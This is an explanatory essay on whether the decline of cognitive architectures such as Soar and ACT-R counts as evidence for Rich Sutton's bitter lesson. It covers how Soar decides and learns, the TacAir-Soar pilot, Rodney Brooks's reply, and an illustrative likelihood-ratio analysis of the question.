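# Is the decline of cognitive architectures evidence for the bitter lesson?

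## What are cognitive architectures, and what does the bitter lesson claim?

A cognitive architecture is a computer program with a fixed set of memories and processes, meant to support all of a mind's abilities once it is given knowledge. The two oldest and most widely used are Soar and ACT-R. From the 1980s, such programs were a leading route to general artificial intelligence, a machine with the breadth of human ability. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, has since overtaken them. *The Bitter Lesson*, by the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019), argues that general methods using ever more computation repeatedly beat AI methods that rely on knowledge researchers build in by hand. The decline of cognitive architectures appears to fit this pattern, since people designed them by hand and neural networks overtook them, but it may have other causes, some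 of which would not support Sutton's claim.

### The fixed part and the part that changes

Langley (2017), in *Progress and Challenges in Research on Cognitive Architectures*, compares a cognitive architecture to the architecture of a building, where the floors, rooms and doors stay fixed while tables, chairs and people come and go. Paul Rosenbloom (2025), in *A Qualitative Comparative Evaluation of Cognitive and Generative Theories*, makes the same distinction between an architecture and its "variable content". The architecture is the fixed mechanism, which includes the memories, the learning methods and the procedure for making decisions. The content is what the mechanism works with, such as rules, facts and parameter values. Neither does anything without the other. For example, according to Soar's manual, the architecture cannot solve any problem until someone adds knowledge of how to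 act.

The ambition behind cognitive architectures came largely from Allen Newell, a founder of AI who wanted a single theory of all cognition. Most AI researchers study one ability, such as vision or planning, in isolation. Newell and his followers wanted to know how the abilities fit together, and they based much of their design on the psychology of human memory and problem solving.

In most architectures the basic unit of know-how is the production rule, an if-then rule that fires when its conditions match the current situation. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a toy example that Newell and Herbert Simon published in 1972, a thermostat made of four rules. One rule turns on the furnace if the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off. Another calls for repairs and turns on an electric heater if the temperature is below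 32. When it is below 32 and the furnace is off, both rules match, so the architecture has to supply a control procedure, separate from the rules, that determines which fires first.

Working memory holds the "current situation" that rules match against: what the program perceives, what it is trying to do, and the intermediate results of its reasoning. These are all written as small symbolic statements such as "B1 is a block" or "B1 is on the table". Early architectures stored nearly all their long-term knowledge as production rules. Present-day Soar has three long-term memories, which John Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, illustrates with the question of when you last saw your mother's sister. Semantic memory stores facts, such as who she is. Episodic memory stores past experiences, such as your last meeting with her. Procedural memory holds the production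 rules, which parse the question, query the other two memories and produce the answer.

### One decision in Soar

Soar treats all purposeful behaviour as choosing and applying operators, which are possible physical or mental actions. It repeats a cycle of taking in new input, proposing operators, selecting one, applying it and sending any output. Soar's *Part V*, a tutorial on planning and learning, uses a puzzle small enough to follow by hand. The aim is to end with exactly one gallon in a three-gallon jug, using a five-gallon jug and a supply of water.

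One move before the puzzle is solved, the small jug is full and the large jug holds three gallons. Working memory lists each jug's volume, contents and remaining space. The proposal rules then fire all at once. One rule proposes filling any jug with space left, and it matches the large jug. Other rules propose emptying either jug or pouring the small one into the large one, which brings the total to four candidate operators.

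Next, rules that compare operators can add preferences: this one is better than that one, this one is best, reject that one. A fixed decision procedure reads the preferences and picks an operator. If there is a winner, further rules apply it by changing working memory or by sending a command to a motor, and the cycle starts again. In the jug puzzle, though, suppose nobody has written any rule that ranks the four moves. The decision procedure has no basis for a choice, and Soar reaches an impasse, in this case a tie. (Soar also reaches an impasse when no rule proposes anything, and when it has selected an operator but has no rule that says how to carry it out.)

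Soar responds to an impasse by opening a subgoal, a separate workspace for resolving it. Inside the subgoal, the same cycle of proposing, selecting and applying runs again to decide which move is best. One way to decide is to try each move on a copy of the jugs. Pouring the small jug into the large one fills the two gallons of space there and leaves one gallon behind, which is the goal. The subgoal therefore returns a rating of pouring as best, which resolves the tie in the original problem. The subgoal and its temporary work are then deleted, and Soar pours. If Soar had tried filling the large jug first, it would have had two full jugs, which is neither a solution nor a dead end, so the look-ahead would have continued through more ties and nested subgoals.

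Soar then learns by a method called chunking. When a subgoal produces a result, Soar traces back through the rules that led to it and collects the facts about the original situation that those rules depended on. Those facts become the conditions of a new production rule, called a chunk, and the result becomes its action. In the jug example, the chunk is roughly "if the goal is one gallon in the three-gallon jug, that jug is full, the other contains three gallons, and pouring is among the proposals, rate pouring as best." The next time the same position comes up, the chunk fires immediately, with no tie, subgoal or search.

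Chunking creates new rules without a programmer, but what it learns depends entirely on the knowledge used in the subgoal. The same tutorial shows how this can go wrong in the missionaries-and-cannibals puzzle, where a boat must carry three of each across a river without cannibals ever outnumbering missionaries on either bank. Moving one missionary alone from a bank with two of each leaves the other missionary outnumbered, and Soar learned to reject that move. But the hand-written rules for moving people never checked how many kinds of passenger were in the boat, so the chunk also rejected moving a missionary together with a cannibal, which is safe and lies on the path to the solution. A person had to rewrite the original rules to fix this. The tutorial also tries a rule of thumb that favours positions with more people across. This makes the search much faster without chunking but hurts it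 with chunking, because Soar stores the rule of thumb's errors as well as what it gets right.

Soar's designers later added reinforcement learning, a second way for it to learn how to choose, which adjusts numerical preferences according to reward. Having these ways to learn doesn't establish how much learning added to Soar's abilities in practice.

### ACT-R and the aim of modelling people

ACT-R, developed by the psychologist John Anderson and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, also has production rules, a working memory and a long-term store of facts. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, writes that ACT-R's priority is modelling human behaviour and Soar's is building general AI agents, though people have used each for the other purpose. ACT-R's design reflects this priority. Soar's working memory can grow without limit, but ACT-R confines it to a fixed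 set of buffers, small holding places that connect the rules to vision, movement, goals and memory. Only one rule fires at a time. Each fact in long-term memory has an activation level that rises with recent and frequent use and affects how quickly ACT-R retrieves it, so a model can be slow or forgetful in the way a person is. ACT-R's counterpart to Soar's chunking, production compilation, merges two rules that fire one after the other, and the merged rule has to form repeatedly before it displaces the originals. (A "chunk" in ACT-R is a bundle of facts in memory, not a learned rule.) In *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, Anderson, Bothell and colleagues also assign ACT-R's modules to distinct regions of the cortex.

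ACT-R is therefore judged by how closely its models match human behaviour. The July 2026 programme of MathPsych (2026), a conference on mathematical psychology, includes a talk about an ACT-R model that learns to sort things into categories. On one task its learning curves matched those of human participants adequately. On another its accuracy fell 9.6 percentage points short of theirs, and the researchers traced most of the gap to the model's simplified set of hypotheses. By this standard, exceeding human accuracy by 9.6 points would have been an equally large error. So when neural networks outscore ACT-R on some benchmark, they usually do better at something it was not designed to maximise. Soar is the better test case, because its makers did want general AI.

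### What declined

Cognitive architectures have lost standing as a route to general AI. In 1991 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published an analysis by Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues of the Soar architecture "as a basis for general intelligence". In 2023 Sumers and colleagues wrote that cognitive architectures had become less popular in the AI community over the last few decades because they work only in domains that logical statements can describe and need many rules written in advance. Rosenbloom, who helped to create Soar, still calls architectures the leading longstanding approach to theories of whole minds, but he calls large language models a highly significant challenger and grants that they currently have far broader coverage.

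Work on cognitive architectures has continued. The fullest census, *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016), puts the total at around three hundred architectures, at least a third of them active. It examines 84 closely, selected for having a working implementation, at least one practical application and several peer-reviewed publications. Of these, 49 were still active, and the 84 together had produced more than 900 practical projects. A single publication or website update in the past year was enough to count as active, which is a low bar. The counts also don't measure progress towards general AI, because only a small number of the architectures, including Soar and ACT-R, explicitly pursued it. Others were built for tasks such as inspecting surfaces or generating music.

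The survey's timeline shows that interest in purely symbolic architectures was strongest from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s, and that most architectures begun after 2000 are hybrids that mix symbols with numerical or neural methods. Kotseruba and Tsotsos left out deep learning because, they argued, it was solving practical problems in limited domains and offered no unified model of intelligence. That view was reasonable in 2016, which gives some idea of how late the reversal came.

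Work on architectures continues. The 45th Soar Workshop met at the University of Michigan in May 2025, and the Soar project lists a 2026 paper at AAAI, a major AI conference. Some of the interest now comes from people who build language agents, programs that use a language model to decide and act. In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Fan and Lan (2026) search ten older architectures for mechanisms that such agents still lack. They treat the old designs as a source of ideas to test and do not claim that the mechanisms will improve performance.

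### What Sutton's essay says

Sutton is best known for his work on reinforcement learning. His essay, dated 13 March 2019, is barely more than a thousand words long. Its thesis is that general methods which make use of computation are, in the end, the most effective, and by a large margin. It rests this on four observations about the history of AI:

1. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
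2. This always helps in the short term, and the researcher finds it satisfying.
3. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way of further progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

Four cases support this. In chess, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later, when search at scale was combined with learning from self-play, in which a program plays against itself to learn how good each position is. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, starting with a contest in the 1970s, and deep learning then went further in the same direction.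 In computer vision, researchers once wrote programs to look for edges, simple solid shapes or hand-designed image features. Modern networks build in only convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector across the whole image, and certain kinds of invariance, and they perform much better.

Search here means trying out many possibilities, and learning means improving from data or experience. Sutton singles them out because both keep producing better results with more computation, almost without limit. He writes that they "seem to scale arbitrarily", which is a little more careful than the way people usually quote him.

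Sutton's reason is that the cost of a unit of computation has fallen exponentially for decades. Researchers mostly plan as if the computation available to them will stay fixed, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. But over slightly more time than a typical research project lasts, far more computation becomes available, which favours methods that can use it. Sutton accepts that using human knowledge and using more computation need not conflict in principle. He thinks they do in practice, because time spent on one is not spent on the other, people become attached to their approach, and hand-built knowledge tends to complicate a method in ways that make it harder to scale.

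His second lesson is that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, so researchers should stop looking for simple ways to represent space, objects, other agents or symmetries. He writes that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run", and that researchers should build in only the methods that let a system discover such things for itself.

A critic could use that last phrase to describe Soar. But the essay never mentions Soar, ACT-R or cognitive architectures. Each of its four cases is a single task on which systems can be compared, and the losing side in each had built in knowledge of that task. A cognitive architecture is meant for every task and consists mostly of mechanism, which in Soar includes both search (the look-ahead in the jug puzzle) and learning (the chunk that came out of it). The decline of cognitive architectures is therefore a further case, to which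 other people have extended Sutton's argument.

### Three explanations

According to the *bitter-lesson explanation*, the architectures lost because hand-built structure performs worse than general learning and search, even with equal resources. Hand-built structure is anything designers fix in advance instead of leaving it for the system to learn, including both domain knowledge and mechanisms like Soar's decision procedure. If this explanation is right, Soar would have fallen behind even with the budget of a modern AI laboratory.

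According to the *resource explanation*, the architectures never had comparable compute, data or engineering effort. With the same inputs they might have kept up, in which case their decline is better evidence of where the money and hardware went than of whether hand-built structure works.

According to the *particular-design explanation*, the architectures failed because their own mechanisms scaled badly. One possible cause is match cost, the computation needed to find which rules apply at a given step. If so, a large budget would not have saved Soar, but other kinds of built-in structure need not fail too. Convolution is also built in, and it survived in Sutton's own vision example.

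More than one of these explanations can be partly true, and the same fact often fits several. Sumers and colleagues complain that architectures need many rules written in advance. Sutton would expect that weakness, but a small project without much data to learn from would also have it. Their other complaint, that architectures are limited to domains that logical statements can describe, sounds more like a fault in one way of representing the world. Rosenbloom sees no reason in principle why cognitive architectures could not cover as much as language models do, unless the computation would take too long to be feasible. A defender of the resource explanation can agree that there is no obstacle in principle. The other two explanations both require that the computation really would take too long, and they disagree about whether this problem is peculiar to designs like Soar's.

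## Does the bitter lesson apply to cognitive architectures at all?

Sutton's essay does not name cognitive architectures, but he had similar programs in mind. On the Sequoia Capital podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that the lesson owed "at least as much" to the era of symbolic AI he had lived through, and was not a response to the events of 2019. Soar, a cognitive architecture with symbolic rules, belongs to that era. But it also searches and learns, which is what Sutton wants AI systems to do. So whether the lesson applies depends on which part of Soar is at issue and how strictly one reads Sutton.

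### What designers can build in

Designers can build in facts about a domain, such as the value of a rook on an open file in chess, or fixed mechanisms, such as Soar's separate memories for facts, experiences and skills. They can also build in general methods of search and learning, which work on any task and, if Sutton is right, keep giving better results as computation grows.

These categories overlap. Convolution is a mechanism, but people build it into vision networks because they know that an object is the same object wherever it appears in an image. A learning method is also a mechanism, since someone writes it once and then leaves it alone. It is general in Sutton's sense if more computation keeps producing more ability, and nobody can tell whether that is true just by reading the design.

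Soar contains all of these. Its domain facts are the production rules that people write for each task, such as the rules about filling and pouring in the jug puzzle. Penn State's *Soar*, an older list of frequently asked questions, gives a deliberately short inventory of its mechanisms: one format for permanent knowledge (production rules), one for temporary knowledge (objects with attributes and values), one way of generating goals (automatic subgoaling) and one way of learning (chunking). Each of these is a decision by Soar's designers about how thinking should be organised. Soar has since gained more kinds of memory and another learning method.

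Soar's general methods are search and chunking. Soar treats every task as a problem space, a set of possible situations plus the operators that lead from one to another. In a puzzle with two water jugs, for example, each situation is a combination of water levels. *Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) presented chunking as a general learning mechanism that acquires rules from a program's experience of pursuing goals.

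AI researchers once used the term "weak methods" for methods that need little knowledge of the task, such as trying each move and keeping the best one. Soar's designers thought such methods were basic to intelligence, and Rosenbloom cites their early work on a "universal weak method", in which the architecture needed only small amounts of added knowledge to produce a range of abilities. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 podcast interview, *Richard Sutton*, Sutton said that search and learning were once called weak because they lacked the power of built-in human knowledge, and that "the weak methods have just totally won." By that account, part of Soar's design used the kind of method that won.

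However, unlike a chess computer, Soar searches only at an impasse, and it then uses chunking to avoid repeating the same search. Rosenbloom writes that cognitive architectures typically keep search manageable by adding control knowledge, either programmed or learned. Sutton complained that researchers built human understanding into early Go programs to reduce the need for search. His complaint applies to control knowledge that a person writes, but not to control knowledge that Soar learns from its own searches. (AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, also learns from its searches which moves deserve attention.) So it matters a great deal how much of the knowledge in working Soar systems came from people.

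### TacAir-Soar

The best-known case is TacAir-Soar, a simulated fighter pilot for large military training exercises. It had to behave enough like a real pilot to be useful to the people taking part. It received a briefing, flew a wide variety of missions without help, and communicated with other pilots and controllers in restricted English. *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and Nielsen, 1998) reports that it flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft in Synthetic Theater of War 1997, a continuous 48-hour exercise. *The Past, Present, and Future of Cognitive Architectures* (Taatgen and Anderson) puts the number at about 100 aircraft among 3,700 computer-controlled vehicles.

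The pilot broke large goals into smaller ones. To fly the mission it might have to intercept an enemy plane, and to intercept the plane it might have to turn to heading 95. Once it reached that heading, it returned to the goal of interception. Taatgen and Anderson put the number of production rules at more than 8,000, while the developers' 1999 article gives over 5,200. The developers wrote the rules by hand, drawing on interviews with experts and on standard military doctrine and tactics.

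Taatgen and Anderson call the system a great success for its purpose, then ask, without answering, how much of that success is due to Soar and how much to clever modellers and good expert advice. The question is awkward for any architecture because, as they point out, an architecture has little theoretical significance if all the intelligence is in the rules added to it.

TacAir-Soar also ran with chunking switched off. Taatgen and Anderson explain that learning would not have contributed to the project's goals, which makes sense for a customer who wants simulated pilots that follow doctrine. But the researchers had originally hoped for pilots that would learn with experience, and there was also a technical reason for caution. Matching newly learned rules could take so much computation that it slowed a program down at a crucial moment. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* describes disabling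 learning as the only alternative for autonomous real-time systems until someone could limit that computation.

So although Soar has a general learning method, this program owed its greatest public success to knowledge that people had typed in. That is good evidence of how people used Soar, but weaker evidence of what Soar could have learned, because nobody tried to make this system learn anything.

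### More mechanism, less content

TacAir-Soar was not unusual in this respect. Rosenbloom writes that much of the content in cognitive architectures is hand-coded, and he takes this partly as a sign that their learning abilities are incomplete. When he compares cognitive architectures with generative ones, mainly large language models, he separates the bare architecture from the full system, which is the architecture plus all its knowledge.

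He judges cognitive architectures more complete than generative ones when the architectures are compared on their own. They typically have more kinds of memory, more ways of learning and more ability to reason about their own reasoning. Generative architectures do not learn while in use (online learning), and they largely lack the slow, deliberate problem solving that Soar does in its subgoals. He judges the generative systems more complete when full systems are compared. Language models can answer far more questions because they have trained on vast amounts of data, while most cognitive systems cover only limited classes of tasks because they contain so little knowledge. Cognitive systems currently come close to the same coverage only if they include a generative model.

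Rosenbloom helped to create Soar, and his comparison is qualitative, so his verdict on the bare architectures deserves some caution. The point about deliberate reasoning is also weaker than it looks. He grants that having a model write out intermediate steps adds a limited form of it, and as Patel pointed out to Sutton in 2025, language models had by then reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The point about online learning is stronger, because although an ordinary language model can use what a person tells it during a conversation, this doesn't change its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training.

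The verdict on full systems is harder to dispute, and it narrows down what went wrong. Soar had the necessary parts but never acquired the knowledge to run them on, and the extra mechanisms did not make up for this. A believer in the bitter lesson would say the knowledge was missing because people had to write it. But one would also expect this result if the project had little data to learn from, or if its learning method could not take in large amounts of knowledge without slowing down.

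### Three versions of the lesson

People who cite the bitter lesson against Soar may have different claims in mind. The weak version is that researchers shouldn't hand-code knowledge of a domain, the middle version is that they shouldn't hand-design the mechanisms of thought, and the strong version is that they should build in nothing except search and learning methods that scale. All three have some basis in Sutton's essay, but his evidence doesn't support them equally.

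The weak version has the best support, since all four of Sutton's historical cases involve systems with hand-built knowledge of chess, Go, speech or images. It counts directly against TacAir-Soar's thousands of rules, but not against Soar as an architecture, provided that Soar can get its knowledge some other way.

A difficulty with that proviso is that chunking, Soar's original learning method, could save Soar from repeating a search, but someone still had to describe the domain. In the jug puzzle, Soar looks ahead by applying hand-written rules about what pouring does. Chunking summarises what those rules imply, including any errors, but it does not learn what pouring does.

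Even the weak version needs a time limit, as Sutton's own chess example shows. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov, examined roughly 200 million positions per second. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen points out that it also evaluated them using about 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge of chess. One feature gave a rook behind a pawn that might be about to capture another pawn about half the credit it would have had on an open file. Deep Blue's developers said this was critical in the second game of the 1997 match.

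That is about as many features as TacAir-Soar had rules, by the higher count of its rules. The two numbers don't measure the same thing, but thousands of pieces of hand-coded knowledge clearly didn't stop Deep Blue from winning. AlphaZero later learned chess from the rules alone, with no hand-made features. Nielsen guesses that the same approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997, though he says he has no evidence for this. If he is right, hand-coding was the correct choice in that decade, even though it was wrong for the long run. Sutton could accept this, since he grants that built-in knowledge helps at first. But his lesson is about what "ultimately" wins, so researchers can't use it to decide when to stop hand-coding.

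The middle version would rule out much more of Soar. Impasses, subgoals and separate memories are guesses about how minds work, and Soar's designers took many of them from human psychology. If hand-designed mechanisms of thought always lose in the end, Soar would have lost even if it had learned all its rules.

Sutton's warning against "building in how we think we think" sounds like this version, and he writes that researchers in speech and games tried to make programs work the way they thought their own minds worked. But the things he says not to build in, such as simple ways of representing space and objects, are what he calls the contents of minds, which he says belong to the outside world. A subgoal isn't a fact about the outside world. None of his cases involves a general-purpose mechanism with learned content losing to a network with fewer such mechanisms. Using the middle version against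 Soar therefore extends the lesson beyond Sutton's evidence, and although the extension may be correct, it needs separate evidence.

The strong version comes from Sutton's advice to build in "only the meta-methods" by which a system can discover the rest. Read literally, it would leave Soar with only search and chunking, and those only if they scale. The fixed decision procedure, rule format and division of memory would have to be removed unless a system learned them for itself. This version would make the decline of cognitive architectures look inevitable, but it is very hard to satisfy.

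### Sutton's own designs

Sutton designs architectures too. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported on a lecture about his search for an agent architecture that is consistent with the bitter lesson. He wants a mind that is general, learns from experience and "contains nothing specific to the world."

In the 2025 interview he described what he calls the common model of the agent, which has four parts:

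- The policy determines what to do in the current situation.
- The value function produces a number for how well things are going. When the number rises, the agent strengthens whatever it just did.
- Perception builds up the agent's sense of where it is now.
- The transition model predicts what will follow from an action.

The value function lets an agent learn from a distant goal. In Sutton's example, a chess agent aims to win the game but can learn from taking a single piece. The capture raises the predicted chance of winning, and that rise immediately reinforces the move that led to it. This is temporal-difference learning, one of the methods Sutton is known for.

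By the definition used for Soar, Sutton's agent is a cognitive architecture, or at least the outline of one. Its parts roughly match Soar's. Soar's rules for proposing and comparing operators serve as a policy, and the numerical preferences in its later reinforcement learning partly serve as a value function. The rules Soar uses to try out a pour on a copy of the jugs are a transition model, but a person wrote them, whereas Sutton's agent learns its transition model by acting and observing the results.

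Sutton later proposed the OaK architecture, short for "Options and Knowledge". In reinforcement learning, an option is a course of action lasting several steps that an agent can choose as a unit. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way* describes an agent that starts with no specific knowledge and learns continually. That fully satisfies the weak version of the lesson. But the decision to give the agent options at all is Sutton's, not something the agent discovers.

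Sutton also relies on some theory of the mind when he makes such decisions. He told Patel that he looks to what thinkers in many fields have classically believed about the mind, and he defends learning by trial and error partly because psychologists find it in animals. Newell could have said something similar about Soar. If the middle version rules out building on theories of how minds work, it applies to Sutton's agent as well.

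The transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models, fails the strong version too. Its designers chose to include an attention mechanism, which lets the network combine information from different places in a text, and chose how to stack the layers. Training sets only the weights within that design. Rosenbloom writes that cognitive and generative architectures are both carefully designed, and that generative ones typically need fewer mechanisms and can be written in a few equations. He adds that some of this simplicity may come from leaving things out.

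Sutton's reply, given in the Sequoia Capital podcast, is that the lesson doesn't mean doing without sophisticated methods: "You need fancy algorithms, but you want fancy algorithms that will scale with computation." This is sensible, and it makes the lesson consistent with both his own agent and the transformer. But the strong version then no longer rules out a mechanism just because a person designed it. A defender of Soar can make the same argument, and the question becomes whether chunking and rule matching could make good use of more computation. That has to be measured for each mechanism, because if "scalable" just means "whatever won", the lesson can't explain why Soar lost.

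### Brooks's objection

In *A Better Lesson*, published about a week after Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that learning systems only move human ingenuity elsewhere. His first example is convolution. He says that making a network learn for itself that objects can appear anywhere in an image would take many orders of magnitude more computation. Sutton already accepts convolution in his essay, so this example is a problem only for the strong version of the bitter lesson.

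Brooks's second example is colour constancy, the ability that lets people see a stop sign as red under many kinds of light. A network trained for self-driving cars lacked this ability and mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. Engineers could build in a stage that corrects for lighting, or they could collect and label a training set large enough for the network to learn the correction. Brooks sees no real difference, because either way people have decided what the system should know and have worked to get it in. He says the same of choosing a network design and a training routine for each problem, and he calls it "sleight of hand" to describe the result as AI succeeding without people.

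Sutton partly agrees with Brooks, who was criticising him, about network design. He told Patel that nothing in gradient descent, the standard training procedure, makes a network generalise well. He said that when a network does generalise well, it is because researchers kept adjusting things until they found a version that worked.

Sutton's better answer is that the human effort a method needs can grow at very different rates. In the podcast he contrasts methods that scale with computation and methods that scale with human input. People had to write TacAir-Soar's rules one by one, and the rules were useful only for flying military aircraft. The transformer also took ingenuity, but people have since used the same design for many tasks. Hand-labelled images fall in between, since each new ability may need a new set of labels. Brooks is right that people put work into both kinds of system, but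 the important difference is how much more work each new ability takes.

His remaining objections concern the resources that deep learning requires. In 2019 he thought it unsustainable that only very large companies could afford to train the biggest networks. He noted that chips were improving more slowly, and that a self-driving car's computers drew about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. He concluded that researchers should count all the resources a method uses, including human ingenuity and energy. His prediction that the trend was unsustainable has not held up well, because the large companies kept paying and the systems kept improving. It is still fair to ask anyone comparing Soar with deep learning for a full count. A comparison that includes the hours spent writing rules, but not the hours spent on network design, data and chips, will understate the human effort that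 deep learning required.

### Are language models an example of the lesson?

Sutton doesn't consider language models the bitter lesson's greatest success, though many people do. He told Patel that they clearly use massive computation, but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, because they learn from text that people wrote. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be "another instance of the bitter lesson." In the later podcast he called them both a positive and a negative example, because they grew enormously by absorbing the internet, but the internet is finite.

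Patel asked why a system couldn't start as a language model and then learn from experience, and cited the Olympiad results as evidence that this was already working. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because a system can work out the consequences of its assumptions by computation, whereas it has to learn about the physical world by acting in it. He also repeated the essay's point that starting from human knowledge is harmless in principle but has always turned out badly in practice.

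The companies that build language models also train them on synthetic data generated by programs, so the supply of human text may not be a firm limit. Sutton calls training on synthetic data a big mistake. His co-founder Khurram Javed argues that people still have to decide which synthetic data is worth having, so human expertise remains the bottleneck. Their company is instead building systems that learn from their own experience, but no system that learns only this way has yet overtaken language models across a comparable range of tasks.

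Their argument shows that the weak version of the lesson is ambiguous. If it means that people should not write knowledge into a system by hand, language models fit it and TacAir-Soar does not. Nobody wrote a rule for each thing a language model learned, and most of its training text already existed for other reasons. But if it means that a system should not depend on human knowledge, language models conflict with it too, because they depend on far more human knowledge than any Soar program does.

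On that stricter reading, the system that overtook cognitive architectures was not a pure case of general learning, because it also used more human knowledge than anyone could have typed into Soar. Its success doesn't show whether the learning or the knowledge mattered more. Sutton claims less for the lesson than many who cite it. He told Patel that it is "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and need not hold for the next seventy years.

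## How much can the decline tell us by itself?

The decline supports the bitter lesson only to the extent that it was more likely if the lesson is true than if a rival explanation is true. The bitter lesson predicts that hand-built systems will lose, and Soar, which was largely hand-built, did lose. But the resource explanation would also lead us to expect Soar to lose, since a project with few resources will usually fall behind whether or not its ideas are any good.

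### The likelihood ratio

Philosophers call this principle the law of likelihood. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* explains, evidence supports one hypothesis over another if the evidence is more probable under the first than under the second. The likelihood ratio, which is the first probability divided by the second, measures how strong the support is. An event that is 95% probable under both hypotheses supports neither over the other.

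To update a belief, one multiplies the odds one held before by the likelihood ratio. Take two hypotheses about architectures like Soar. *Weak* means that they would have lost even with equal resources, and *competitive* means that with equal resources they would have kept up. Then:

odds after = odds before × (probability of decline if weak ÷ probability of decline if competitive)

Suppose someone starts at even odds. *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) recommends this as one of the options for reasoning about a single historical case, because it favours neither side. All the probabilities that follow are illustrative rather than measured.

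A weak architecture would almost certainly have declined (say, with probability 0.95), but a competitive one with a small fraction of its rivals' resources would probably have declined too (say, 0.80). The likelihood ratio is then about 1.19, so the decline raises the probability that the architecture was weak from 50% to only about 54% (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80)).

Now suppose that both sides had equal resources. A competitive architecture might still have declined through bad luck or a change of fashion, but the probability would be much lower, say 0.20. The ratio is then 4.75, and belief in "weak" rises to about 83%. Both calculations use the same evidence, Soar's decline, and differ only in how likely that decline would have been if Soar had been competitive.

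### Why did the resources go elsewhere?

Whether unequal resources make the decline weak evidence depends on why they were unequal. Suppose that patients who take a new drug recover less often than patients who don't. If doctors happened to give the drug mostly to older people, age is a confounder, which is something else that differed between the two groups and affected the result. A fair comparison should correct for it. If instead the drug keeps people awake and lack of sleep slows their recovery, sleep is a mediator, one of the steps by which the drug does harm. Correcting for sleep would hide part of that harm.

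Resources could be a confounder or a mediator in Soar's decline. They are a confounder if money and hardware went elsewhere for reasons unrelated to Soar's promise, for instance because chips made for video games happened to suit neural networks. In that case, the 54% figure is about right. If funders turned away because Soar's results disappointed them, resources are partly a mediator, and the gap in resources is evidence that Soar was weak.

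Both could be partly true. If a competitive architecture had an even chance of attracting equal resources, its probability of declining would be 0.50, halfway between 0.80 and 0.20, and belief in "weak" would rise to about 66%.

People can check whether the gap existed instead of averaging over both possibilities, but then the gap should enter the calculation as an observation too. Fairfield and Charman multiply the probabilities of the pieces of evidence, working out each new one on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Suppose that a weak architecture had a 0.80 chance of ending up short of resources, and a competitive one 0.50. The probability of both the gap and the decline is then 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76 if Soar was weak and 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40 if it was competitive. With these numbers the answer is again about 66%. But if the gap had nothing to do with merit, it was equally probable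 on both hypotheses, so it cancels out and the answer returns to 54%.

| Why resources differed | Probability of decline if competitive | Likelihood ratio | Belief in "weak" afterwards | Decibels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasons unrelated to merit | 0.80 | 1.19 | 54% | 0.7 |
| Partly because of poor results | 0.50 | 1.90 | 66% | 2.8 |
| They did not differ | 0.20 | 4.75 | 83% | 6.8 |

The last column is in decibels, a scale that Fairfield and Charman borrow from sound and define as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. They cite the statistician I. J. Good, who thought one decibel was about the smallest change in belief that people could reliably quantify. They suggest about 30 decibels, a ratio of a thousand to one, as the threshold for decisive evidence. By these standards, the decline is barely detectable as evidence if the gap was unrelated to merit, and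 even a contest with equal resources would have fallen far short of decisive.

Not everyone would accept this way of calculating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the classical school of statistics rejects the law of likelihood, and that some of the law's strongest supporters apply it only where hypotheses give exact, objective probabilities. "Competitive" is too vague to give such probabilities, since it could mean anything from keeping pace on a few tasks to beating language models. Fairfield and Charman themselves warn that numbers like these are partly arbitrary, but think the exercise helps show where people disagree. In Soar's case, the disagreement is mostly about the second column of the table.

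The order of events should help show what role resources played in the decline. Resources look more like a mediator if funders left after Soar had lost a fair comparison, and more like a confounder if the money was already going elsewhere before anyone had made such a comparison.

### Could a good approach have lost early?

Even if funders did respond to results, they could respond only to those available at the time. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed why this matters in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), which analysed technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Puffert's *Path Dependence* reproduces an example in which technique A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 for every ten adoptions, while technique B is worth only 4 at first but gains 3 for every ten. After 30 adoptions each, they would be equal, and after 90,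 B would be worth 31 and A only 19.

But B never gets its first user. Each newcomer compares B's 4 with A's 10 or more and sensibly chooses A, which improves A further. Economists call this lock-in. They call a process path-dependent if its outcome depends on earlier events, not just on present conditions.

AI methods plausibly also improve with use, because each new user may write tools, train students and find bugs. If so, funders could have abandoned Soar solely because of its results and still have learned little about what a large Soar project could do. They would have seen how it performed with few resources, but "weak" and "competitive" describe how it would have performed with many. This weakens the mediator argument and moves the 0.50 in the table part of the way back towards 0.80.

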